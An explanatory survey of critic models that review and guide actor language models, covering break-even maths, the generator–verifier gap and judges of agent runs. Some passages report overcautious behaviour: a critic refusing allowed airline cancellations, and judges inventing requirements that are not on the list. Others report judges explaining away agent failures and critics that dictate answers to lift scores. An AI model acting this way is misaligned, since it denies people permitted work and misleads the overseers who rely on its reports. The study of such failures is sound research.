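# Weaker, equal and stronger critics: how the capability gap between critic and actor models affects revision

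## How a critic guides an actor, and how the gap between them is measured

In critique-based revision, one language model attempts a task, a second model comments on the attempt, and the first tries again with those comments. The first model is the actor (also called the generator, policy or base model in papers), and the second is the critic. The term "critic" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a network that outputs a numerical estimate of future reward, but a language-model critic writes its comments in prose.

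The actor and critic need not be equally good at the task. Pairing unequal models can be practical, because many of the strongest models run only on their makers' servers, where customers cannot retrain them, while anyone with modest hardware can retrain a small open model. For this reason, *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small open critic to guide a large proprietary actor. Such a pairing may not work, since a critic that could not have done the task may miss the actor's mistakes or object to things the actor got right. But checking work often takes less skill than producing it.

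### One loop, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline's booking desk. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test reads a written policy and changes reservations by calling functions in the booking software. The policy, as quoted in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), permits a cancellation on any of four grounds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason. The software rejects some bad calls, such as one that names a payment method the customer does not have, but it does not check the cancellation rule, so a call that breaks the rule still cancels the reservation.

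Suppose a customer booked an economy seat three days ago without insurance and now wants to cancel because her plans have changed. The actor looks up the reservation and proposes a call to the cancellation function, which is the attempt. Before the call goes out, the critic receives the conversation, the policy and the proposed call. It writes that the agent should decline because the booking is more than 24 hours old, the airline has not cancelled the flight, and an economy fare without insurance does not qualify. The actor reads this critique, drops the call and declines the customer's request, which is the revision. Yao and colleagues score a run by checking that the final database matches the single correct end state, which here is an unchanged database, and that the customer got any information she needed.

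Jiang and colleagues describe a similar run. A customer wanted to switch to a nonstop flight and get a refund for a checked bag, and the actor was about to process the change with a travel certificate. The critic objected that certificates are non-refundable under the airline's policy. The actor used the customer's gift card instead, and the $61 refund went through.

The critic supplies only the middle step. An actor may ignore a good critique or lack the skill to carry it out. *Opera* (2026), which studies critics for long coding runs, finds that critics are most valuable where the agent can act on feedback but cannot correct its errors alone. An actor may also follow a bad critique. If the same customer had held a business ticket, a critic that misread the fare class would have raised a false alarm, and an actor that followed it would have refused a cancellation that the policy allows.

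### Where the critique enters a run

In the airline example the critique arrives before the action takes effect. Jiang and colleagues write this down as a short algorithm. From the history *h* the actor proposes an action *â*; the critic writes a critique *c* from *h* and *â*; the actor then produces its final action *a* from *h*, *â* and *c* together, and the software executes only *a*. On airline and retail tasks they call the critic only when the proposed action would change the database, as a booking or a cancellation does. Taken literally, this trigger has a hole in it: an actor that wrongly refuses a valid cancellation proposes no change, so the critic never sees the mistake. (One of their worked examples does show the critic objecting to a plain message to the customer, so the trigger may have been looser in practice.)

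A critic can also give advice during a run without being asked to approve a particular action. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, show the critic everything the agent has done and observed so far, then add the critic's analysis and suggestions to the agent's context before it continues. For the airline agent, useful advice might be to look up the booking date and the insurance before promising anything. They try three ways of timing the advice: at a step drawn at random from a preset window, with a fixed probability at every step, or through a tool named call_critic that the agent can use to ask for help. Random timing needs no change to the agent's prompt but may interrupt when advice isn't useful. With the tool, the result depends partly on how well the agent recognises that it is stuck.

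Finally, the critique can come after a run has failed, to guide another attempt. Reflexion, a 2023 method, stores written reflections on past failures for use in later attempts, and Retroformer trains a separate model to revise the agent's prompt based on what happened. Both require a task that can be restarted. A benchmark can restore its database after an agent wrongly cancels a flight booking, but in real use the airline may already have sold the seat to someone else.

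On a mathematics problem these distinctions mostly don't matter, because a draft answer changes nothing in the world. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple procedure in which the actor answers a question, the critic reads the question and answer and writes a critique, and the actor answers again given the question, its first answer and the critique.

### Weaker, equal and stronger

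A critic is weaker than its actor if it is worse at the actor's task, stronger if it is better, and equal if the two are equally good. The most common equal critic is the actor's own model under a different prompt, which researchers call self-critique. When the critic and actor are different models, researchers usually measure the gap by parameter count or solo score. Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights in a model, which is easy to look up if the maker publishes it. Solo score is each model's success rate when it does the task alone.

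These yardsticks can disagree. Polezhaev and colleagues ran several models without a critic on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four steps of reasoning across documents. With twenty passages supplied per question, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of 30 billion parameters, succeeded on 28.4% and Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion, on 46.6%. As a critic for the 30-billion model, the 27-billion one would be slightly weaker by size and much stronger by score. (Size is slippery even on its own terms: the "A3B" means that only about 3 billion of the 30 billion parameters are active at a time.)

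The solo score also depends on the set-up. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Qwen3-30B-A3B by ten points when the passages came with the question, but the two nearly tied, at 20.1% and 19.9%, when they had to search Wikipedia. A claim that a critic is "stronger" therefore needs to specify the task.

Sometimes the solo score is missing. Jiang and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet as the actor and open models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters as critics, but they do not report how well those open models serve customers on their own. Judging by their size, the critics are probably weaker than the actor, but this is a guess.

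Neither measure accounts for whether the critic has been trained to criticise. A prompted critic is an off-the-shelf model with instructions to criticise, while a trained critic has had its weights changed to make its critiques more useful. This difference can outweigh a large gap in ability. On MuSiQue with passages, a trained 4-billion-parameter critic helped a 4-billion-parameter actor more than a prompted Kimi K3 did. Comparing a small trained critic with a large prompted one changes both strength and training, so Polezhaev and colleagues also test the 4-billion-parameter critic as it was before training to isolate the effect of training.

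A capable critic can also raise the actor's score by solving the task itself and dictating the answer, which has little to do with criticism. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that training may push a critic towards this on short, single-step tasks without tools. The improved score then mostly measures the critic's own skill at the task.

### Fixes, breaks and oracles

Revision can turn a wrong attempt into a right one, and it can do the reverse. The fix rate is the share of wrong first attempts that are right after revision. The break rate is the share of right first attempts that are wrong after revision. Net gain is the success rate after revision minus the success rate before it. If the actor gets a share *p* of the tasks right at first, then

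net gain = (1 − *p*) × fix rate − *p* × break rate,

so a critic earns its keep only while the first term is larger than the second.

Suppose an actor gets 60 tasks out of 100 right, and two critics comment on all 100 attempts. The numbers are invented.

| | Wrong attempts fixed (of 40) | Right attempts broken (of 60) | Right after revision | Right after revision if only wrong attempts go to the critic |
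|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious critic | 10 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Aggressive critic | 25 | 15 | 70 | 85 |

Both critics raise the actor's accuracy from 60% to 70%, so a paper that reported only the final score would make them look interchangeable. The cautious critic can safely be run on every attempt, while the aggressive one finds far more errors but has to be kept away from correct attempts. Xi and colleagues got both types when they trained critics with different rewards, and neither type gave a satisfactory final accuracy. The aggressive critic makes 25% of the right attempts wrong, which is 15% of all attempts. A paper can report either figure as the rate of change from right to wrong, so the denominator is worth checking.

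The rates of fixes and breaks are harder to measure in agent tasks. If the critic steps in halfway through a run, there is no finished first attempt to compare with, so researchers run the agent separately with and without the critic and compare the averages. Matching those runs task by task does not recover the fixes and breaks, because many tasks will flip between success and failure across two runs even with no critic involved. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single try, but its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight tries at the same task was under 25%.

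The last column of the table shows the effect of an oracle, a source of the true answer or outcome. Every experiment needs the truth to score the final result, and many also use it to reward a critic during training. Neither use distorts the comparison, but using an oracle at test time to decide which attempts the critic sees does. The critic then sees only wrong attempts, so the break rate is zero by construction. The aggressive critic rises from 70 to 85 only because it no longer has to tell right attempts from wrong ones. Xi and colleagues point out that methods built on prompting typically assume such an oracle and often stall without it.

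Guidance after a failed run relies on the same assumption, since it requires knowing that the run failed. A programmer with a good test suite has that signal, but the airline doesn't, because only the benchmark's designers have a copy of what the database should look like.

### Prompting and training a critic

Prompting does not change the model's weights. Jiang and colleagues instruct their critic to check the proposed action and its arguments against the policy, and to make sure that the agent carries out valid requests without inventing rules.

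Supervised fine-tuning changes the critic's weights by training it to imitate good critiques, each paired with a task and an attempt at it. These examples may come from people, a stronger model, or the critic itself. Jiang and colleagues, for example, keep the critic's own critiques from runs in which it objected at least once and the task then succeeded.

Reinforcement learning can train a critic without example critiques, as long as the results of its critiques can be scored. In group-relative methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the critic writes several critiques of the same attempt, the actor continues from each, and each critique receives the reward *R* of its continuation. Training then makes a critique more or less likely according to its advantage, (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation. If 4 of 16 critiques lead to success, those four get an advantage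 of about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. If all sixteen lead to success or all lead to failure, the group provides no training signal, and Polezhaev and colleagues discard it.

### Where the question came from

The question took its present form in June 2022, when Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* whether a model that can tell that an answer is poor can also point out the flaw. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned each model to answer questions, judge answers, criticise them and revise them, so every critic was exactly as able as its actor. They compared models of different designs by their error on held-out human demonstrations. They also measured three abilities on one scale. Generation is the average quality of a single answer. Discrimination is the average quality of the answer the model picks from two. Critique is the same measure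 when the answer picked is the one whose critique exposes the less serious flaw, with a human or an oracle confirming that the flaw is real. Where discrimination scores higher than critique, the model detects faults that it does not state. This happened on summaries of short texts, by about the same margin at every model scale. On small synthetic tasks, discrimination also scored higher for logic puzzles, but critique scored higher for addition and reading comprehension. Revision helped the larger models but gave the small ones little or no improvement. Even the larger models needed the best of several critiques to do better than a control that many later studies omit, in which the actor revises its answer without a critique.

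## Why checking can be easier than doing, and when that helps revision

A hard Sudoku may take an hour to fill in, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. If checking is also easier than doing for language models, a critic can catch mistakes in work that it could not have produced, and a small model might usefully supervise a large one. But the actor may still lose more successes to the critic's false alarms than it gains from the mistakes the critic catches.

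### When a critic breaks even

Let *p* again be the share of first attempts that are right. The critic objects to a wrong attempt with probability *d* (detection) and to a right one with probability *a* (false alarm). An objection to a wrong attempt leads to a right one with probability *r* (repair), and a false alarm ruins a right attempt with probability *b*. If the actor changes its answer only when the critic objects, the fix rate is *dr* and the break rate is *ab*, so

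success after revision = *p*(1 − *ab*) + (1 − *p*)*dr*.

Net gain is positive while (1 − *p*)*dr* is larger than *pab*, which gives the break-even condition

*p* < *dr* / (*dr* + *ab*).

Suppose a critic catches 60% of wrong attempts and the actor repairs 40% of those it catches. The critic also flags 20% of right attempts, and the actor ruins 30% of those. Then *dr* is 0.24, *ab* is 0.06, and revision breaks even at *p* = 0.8. The table compares this critic with one that flags only 5% of right attempts but is otherwise the same.

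| First attempts right | Right after revision, 20% false alarms | Right after revision, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 87.0% | 91.1% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 94.8% |

The first critic raises one actor's accuracy from 50% to 59% but lowers another's from 90% to 87%. Cutting the critic's false alarm rate to 5% makes little difference to the weaker actor's gain, but it raises the break-even point, the starting accuracy above which the critic does harm, to about 94%. The critic therefore now helps the actor that starts at 90%.

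*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) restates the same condition as a requirement that the fix rate exceed the break rate multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the actor's accuracy before revision. That multiplier is 3 for an actor that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a critic that breaks more than 1 in 19 right attempts lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

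More rounds of revision don't remove the limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models many rounds on a single question, assuming that the chances of keeping a right answer and of fixing a wrong one stay constant. The probability of a right answer then converges to the fix rate divided by the sum of the fix and break rates, which is the same break-even point. If every question had the first critic's rates, the actors that start at 50% and 90% would both drift towards 80%.

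Real models show the pattern the formula predicts. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models without extended reasoning reviewed and revised their own answers to materials-science questions. They made 342 answers worse and 233 better, a net loss of 2.1%. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions, where most first answers were right, and 1.1% on hard ones. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer turned wrong, the main cause was a false alarm, in which the model reported a problem that did not exist and changed the answer to fix it.

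The damage from a false alarm also depends on whether the task is open-ended or multiple-choice. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) applies the same sum to models revising their own work, and puts the chance of ruining a right answer near 1 on open-ended tasks, since almost any change to a right answer makes it wrong. On a multiple-choice question with *K* options, random changes ruin a right answer at most about (*K* − 1)/*K* of the time. The 30% in the example therefore assumes that the actor usually keeps a right answer when criticized.

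All of these numbers are illustrations, and the worst way to use the formula would be to measure *d*, *a*, *r* and *b* for one pair of models and carry them over to another. Reitich gave two models the same 500 arithmetic problems. Alone, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% and Mistral 34.6%. Each then solved the problems again with the other's worked solution in view. With Mistral's solutions, Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, and fell to 67.4%. With Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 of 327 wrong answers, broke 10 of 173 right ones, and rose to 85.2%. Swapping the roles changed the fix rate from 40% to 80% and the break rate from 27% to 6%. (Neither model criticised anything here, and Mistral finished close to Llama's solo score, so much of its gain may be copying.)

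### Many comments in one run

When a critic comments at every step of an agent's run, the risk of harm accumulates. Suppose each comment has an independent 1% chance of ruining a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Over 20 steps, the comments would ruin about 18% of those runs (1 − 0.99²⁰). An agent that succeeds 90% of the time without a critic would lose about 16 percentage points, while fixing every run that would otherwise have failed would gain back only 10.

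Assuming independence probably overstates the loss. A critic that misreads one rule will tend to repeat the same false alarm in some runs and raise none in others. The agent may also have time to recover from a false alarm early in a run. But a break rate that looks negligible on a single answer can still ruin a long run, which is a reason to call the critic only at steps where its comment is likely to be worth the risk.

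The steps are also harder to check than a finished proof. A proof is complete when the checker reads it, and everything that bears on its validity should be on the page. When the airline agent proposes a cancellation, the critic has to judge it before there is a result, and if it waits for one, the seat may be gone. The critic also sees only what the agent looked up, so if the agent never looked up the insurance, the critic can't tell from the record whether the customer has any. Evidence of a mistake can also arrive late. An agent that promises a refund in its second message may not find the rule against it until its tenth, so a critic has little reason to object when the promise is made.

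A critic that lacks evidence can add errors as well as miss them. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) shows this in a much simpler task, correcting speech-recognition transcripts. A model that reviewed its own drafts without hearing the recording changed 31.9%, 16.3% and 12.8% of the error-free drafts in three collections. It changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", but left the phrase alone when it had the audio. With the audio, it damaged fewer words in all three collections, though it also repaired slightly fewer. Some of the percentages are based on few error-free drafts and count changes in spelling alone, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

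A written policy, by contrast, can make checking easier than doing. The actor has to work out what the airline customer wants, find the right records, choose among many possible actions and explain the outcome. The critic can check the cancellation just by comparing a few facts about the booking with the four listed grounds. Jiang and colleagues rely on a small model being good enough for this kind of checking. This is plausible for the cancellation rule, but less so for a request such as "find me a better itinerary", where the critic has no list to check against.

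### The generator–verifier gap

Researchers call the difference between how well a model produces solutions and how well it checks them the generator–verifier gap, or generation–verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a formal definition, in terms of the improvement that comes from filtering. A generator *f* produces many answers to each problem. A verifier *g* scores them, and the scores set how much weight each answer keeps. If *J* is the average quality of a set of answers, then

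gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*'s answers, weighted by *g*) − *J*(*f*'s answers).

When *g* accepts or rejects each answer, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. When *f* and *g* are the same model, the gap measures how much the model can gain by filtering its own work. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement, because a generator that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point.

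A positive gap doesn't guarantee that revision will work. If the first critic from the table filters 100 attempts by the actor that is right half the time, it accepts 40 right attempts and 20 wrong ones, so accuracy among the accepted attempts is 66.7% and the gap is 16.7 points. If it filters 100 attempts by the actor that is right 90% of the time, it accepts 72 right and 4 wrong, so accuracy is 94.7% and the gap is 4.7 points. Filtering improves accuracy for both actors, and it would for any imperfect actor as long as the critic objects to wrong attempts more often than to right ones. But when the second actor revises on this critic's advice, its accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

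When the critic rejects 18 right attempts, a filter can discard them without lowering accuracy, because 72 other right ones remain to choose from. A revising actor reworks all 18 and ruins 5.4 of them on average, while it repairs only 2.4 of its 10 wrong ones. So when the actor is already good, revision needs a much better critic than filtering does. However, an agent that gets only one try at a booking cannot filter finished runs.

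Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models from 2023 and 2024 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and checked each answer once. The smallest models solved some of the mathematics problems but gained nothing from checking their own answers. With the more stable ways of asking for a verdict, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute, and the data are consistent with a linear relationship with the logarithm of compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

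They also tested generators and verifiers in different combinations. With the other model held fixed, a more capable verifier widened the gap and a more capable generator narrowed it. A small model checking a large one did not reliably produce any gain. Jiang and colleagues propose this pairing, so a general rule that checking is easy can't explain whatever success it has with airline bookings, and the policy or the training must contribute.

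The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, it was below one percentage point for every model, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact has no independent way to check it. Checking a Sudoku grid takes far less computation than solving one, but a model still has to be able to carry out the check, and on four-by-four grids only the largest models benefited. Qwen-2 72B was right on 8.8% of its attempts and gained 17 points by filtering them, while the 7-billion-parameter version was right on 2.1% and gained nothing.

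Later work complicates the scaling result. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, using essentially the same measure, the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Newer reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from checking their own answers and gained the most from checking those of other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Verifiers also accepted wrong answers more often when those answers resembled the solutions they would write themselves.

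Lu and colleagues think the strong models gain little from self-checking because they already check while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This hypothesis is based on keywords, but it would explain why the trend that Song and colleagues found in older models did not carry over. It also means that "equal critic" covers two different cases: another model with the same solo score but different habits, and the actor's own model, which has the same blind spots that produced the error.

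Much as before, mathematics and logic puzzles gave larger gains than questions about facts or specialised science. Matrix multiplication gave smaller gains than Sudoku because the models had no shortcut for checking a product.

### Whose errors are hard to catch

The gap combines the checker's detection and false-alarm rates, and its size also depends on how many errors the generator makes. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the two rates separately. It used 15 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, as both generators and checkers on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Every model attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers picked eight attempts per model and problem, half of them right and half wrong where possible. Each checker reasoned in writing about these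 attempts and gave a verdict on each.

Errors by strong authors were much harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues counted only problems on which every author had produced at least one wrong answer. Rejection rates fell in the same way across subjects and for nearly all checkers, and they still fell when two of the Qwen3 models reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Checkers mostly accepted more than 70% of right answers, and this rate rose only slightly with the author's strength.

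Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes authors make. Weak authors contradict themselves, make simple arithmetic errors or never state an answer, whereas a strong author may miss a case early on and then reason coherently to the wrong conclusion. When a separate model examined 98,782 wrong answers, it found fewer of these superficial errors in stronger authors' work. Two other factors may add to the drop from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and their similarity could make the errors harder to see, as Lu and colleagues would predict. The few answers marked wrong for a strong author are also more likely to include correct ones, because of mistakes in the answer key. Neither factor easily explains a decline across so many pairs and three subjects.

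A stronger actor therefore makes revision less likely to help, for two reasons. If *r*, *a* and *b* stay as in the first example and only *d* falls, from 0.68 to 0.17, the break-even point drops from 82% to 53%. The stronger actor's own success rate is also higher, so it is more likely to be above the break-even point, where revision does more harm than good.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports the same effect when the checker is a fixed set of software tests. On three coding benchmarks, incorrect programs from more capable models passed the tests more often. For verifiers that output a score, Iyengar attributes the effect to the acceptance threshold, which may suit one generator but be too lenient for another. A critic that writes prose has no such threshold, though a user can ask it to be stricter and accept more false alarms.

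Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were better checkers, and that the relationship was nearly linear when averaged over all problems. But it changed with difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlations were above 0.9. On hard mathematics, balanced accuracy (the average of the acceptance rate for right answers and the rejection rate for wrong ones) levelled off at about 65%, and better solvers checked hardly any better. On easy problems, two models could both solve nearly everything and still differ noticeably as checkers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B, for example, were about 10 points apart.

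Solving ability may matter this much because the checkers, judging by their written verdicts, often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems their own solutions were often wrong, and they then rejected correct answers that didn't match. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms on the hard set, its own solution contained a mistake. A checker that works this way does the task again, so it benefits little even when checking could be easier than doing.

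Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters. The two gave similar gains on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and on answers from strong actor models, but those gains were about 10 points or less. A small checker can match a large one in these conditions because neither catches many errors.

Other tests find a weaker link between capability and detection. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used disagreement between two models to predict whether an answer was wrong, and tested whether the prediction improved when the second model was more capable than the first. It did on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions (correlation 0.63), which fits the idea that a checker needs knowledge the answering model lacks. The relation was not significant on multiple-choice knowledge questions or school mathematics, and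 on the multiple-choice questions the best results came from models of equal size but different families. These results measure how well disagreement predicts errors, and a model whose disagreement is useful may still be unable to say what went wrong.

A critic's instructions can matter as much as the model used. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges read worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required calculation step. Judges of every size passed 78–99% of these solutions, and the largest, at 26 billion parameters, passed 95.3%. But the judges were asked whether the answer followed, so a pass is defensible where a reader can infer the missing step. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of invented facts, compared with 4.7% of deleted steps. A critic told to look for missing steps might have done better on both, but the experiment does not settle that.

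*Hard2Verify* (2025) appears to confirm directly that checking is easier than doing, but its comparison sets a low bar for checking. Three models each checked their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems step by step, and their judgments were compared with human labels. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. However, a checker that approved every step would agree with the humans on exactly the steps that were right, so the two shares would be equal. To score higher, a checker only has to catch slightly more errors than correct steps it rejects.

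Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote amplifies such shared errors. When there are many candidate answers, extra votes lower the share of accepted answers that are correct if they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Iyengar found this effect on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

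### Judging what agents did

Fewer experiments test detection on agent runs, and the checkers in them are worst at noticing failure. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested how well multimodal models judge about 1,300 runs in which agents used websites and desktop software. The judges approved too many runs, and some explained away the agent's mistakes in their written reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 accepted 96% of the successful runs but flagged only 42% of the failures. A two-step prompting method raised the share of failures flagged to 55% and lowered the share of successes accepted to 94%.

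As the first stage of a critic, such a judge would be more useless than dangerous. Its false-alarm rate is only 4%. If the actor repaired and ruined attempts at the rates in the earlier example, break-even would be at about 93%, and the main cost would be the 58% of failures that pass without comment. (A critic that comments during the run, without seeing how it ends, could well do worse on both counts.)

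Part of the difficulty of checking is access to evidence. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a model judge with hand-written checking code on 120 computer tasks, using human verdicts as the standard. The code agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and the model judge agreed with them on 95. The two were much closer on individual checklist items, at 97.3% and 92.2%, but a task has several items, and one wrong verdict can make the result for the whole task wrong. The gap was wider for terminal work, where the code could inspect the application's state directly but the judge saw only a narrow window of text. The judge had to infer the rest, as would a stronger judge with the same window.

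Long runs are harder to check when the judge has to follow the steps along the way. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), judges must work out which subgoal each step serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step makes progress on it. Because runs can have hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals, designing the judge took extensive experiments. Checking only the final state avoids this difficulty, but the result comes too late to guide the run.

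*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking agents' work against lists of requirements. Sometimes the models treated partial evidence as full success, and sometimes they added requirements that were not on the list. In coding tasks GPT-5.4 tended to add requirements, often by treating optional conditions as compulsory. On average the models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% in research tasks and 20.6% in coding tasks. Two critics with similar overall scores can therefore differ in that one raises many false alarms and the other misses many errors, and they would suit different actors under the break-even formula. The low overlap also makes combining critics look more promising than the results from Iyengar's mathematics judges do.

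Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) try to make checking easier in *FormalJudge* by splitting it into parts. A language model answers small factual questions about the run and turns the user's request into explicit logical constraints. A conventional program, called a constraint solver, then checks whether the facts satisfy them. In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March. A judge that reads the whole run might approve the bookings because the total is $750, but the solver compares the two dates and rejects them.

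With this method, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents with over 90% accuracy. This is some of the best evidence here that a weak model can check a strong one. It also fits the earlier point about written policies, since stating the rule is much harder than applying it. However, the labels came from a vote of three frontier models, with no human verdicts. The accuracy figure therefore measures agreement with that panel and would not reveal errors that the panel and the judge share.

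### From an objection to a repair

Even perfect detection would not determine *r*. In tests by Saunders and colleagues, models that detected faults in summaries without stating them had a reasonable *d* but little information to give the actor. A bare "this is wrong" lets a system sample another answer, but the actor may repeat the mistake. Reitich therefore separates tests that end in a verdict from tests that compare answers before and after revision.

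*MatSciBench* indicates roughly how often revision fails at this later stage. Among the wrong answers that stayed wrong after self-review, the model repeated the same answer in 56.1% of cases, which may mean that it detected no error or that it detected one but could not fix it. In another 28.1%, it replaced one wrong answer with a different wrong one. In 9.8%, the review identified the wrong part of the solution as the error. At least some of these cases would count as successes in a test of detection, since the model rejected a wrong answer.

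Material given to the actor can also make its revisions worse. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it worked alone and 100 when the prompt also contained material from another model. The programs, instructions and tests were the same in both cases.

*FormalJudge* suggests that specific feedback helps revision. When agents revised using feedback on the constraints they had violated, their accuracy rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds, while feedback from ordinary model judges didn't help or made results worse. Those judges also detected fewer problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better detection and how much from clearer repair instructions. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that keeps the actor and its first attempts fixed and changes only the critique.

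## Changing the critique while the actor stays fixed: writing, reasoning and code

In an early experiment of this kind, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) divided the repair of programs for Python puzzles into steps. A model writes a program. If the program fails its unit tests, a second model reads it and the error message and explains what went wrong. The first model then uses the explanation to write a new version. Because the explanation is a separate step, the researchers could change who wrote it and keep everything else the same.

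When a model critiqued and repaired its own programs, repair was often no better than starting again. Olausson and colleagues compared repair with fresh sampling, allowing the same total number of programs for each. On APPS, the harder of their two sets of puzzles, repair beat fresh sampling by up to 8% with GPT-4 but gained very little with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did 5% better than fresh sampling when it wrote ten programs and tried to repair each failure once, but 3% worse when it wrote two and tried to repair each failure ten times.

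Explanations from a stronger model helped more than the actor's own. Code Llama, an open model with 13 billion parameters, received explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 received them from GPT-4. All of these pairs beat both self-repair and fresh sampling from the same actor at every budget.

Human explanations helped even more. Sixteen programmers explained what was wrong with 40 failing programs written by GPT-4, with two people assigned to each program, and GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. The repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time with human explanations, compared with 33.3% with GPT-4's own. On competition-level puzzles, the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%. Only 2 of the 80 human explanations contained code, so GPT-4 was not just copying a solution. The likelier reason is that the human explanations were more accurate. Olausson and colleagues judged 7 of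 the 80 human explanations to be plainly wrong, compared with 32 of 80 from GPT-4.

All these models are now outdated. The critic also received only programs that had failed the unit tests, so the results cover only the fix rate.

### Larger critics and larger actors

Unit tests can't check a short story, and there is no single right way to improve one. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing assignments, to test whether a critique that helps one actor helps every actor. They ran two comparisons with untrained models. In one, the same actor revised the same draft twice, once with a smaller critic's comments and once with a larger critic's. In the other, a smaller and a larger actor each revised the same draft with the same critique.

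The table shows how much difference the larger model made on three measurements, all on a ten-point scale. A model judge rated the quality of each critique without seeing the revision. A judge that saw the revision rated adherence, meaning how fully the actor carried out the critique. The gain is the rise in score from draft to revision, according to WritingBench's automatic evaluator.

| What changed | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain |
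|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 8B → 32B, actor Qwen3-4B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Critic 8B → 32B, actor Qwen3-8B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Critic 8B → 32B, actor Qwen3-32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Critic 8B → 70B, actor Llama-3.2-3B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Critic 8B → 70B, actor Llama-3.1-8B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |
| Actor Qwen3 4B → 32B, same critique | fixed | +1.296 | +0.375 |
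| Actor Qwen3 8B → 32B, same critique | fixed | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Actor Llama 3B → 70B, same critique | fixed | +1.759 | +0.561 |
| Actor Llama 8B → 70B, same critique | fixed | +1.094 | +0.322 |

Larger critics always wrote better-rated critiques, but actors gained only 0.09 points more from them on average. Larger actors gained an average of 0.39 points more than smaller ones from identical critiques, about four times as much. The third row is the most relevant to weak critics: replacing a critic a quarter of the size of the 32-billion-parameter actor with the actor's own model produced almost no extra gain.

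Still, the results suggest that larger critics help somewhat. All five differences in gain are positive, and for the Llama-3.1-8B actor, a larger critic increased the gain nearly half as much as a larger actor did. The table gives only differences, so it doesn't show how much the smaller critics achieved.

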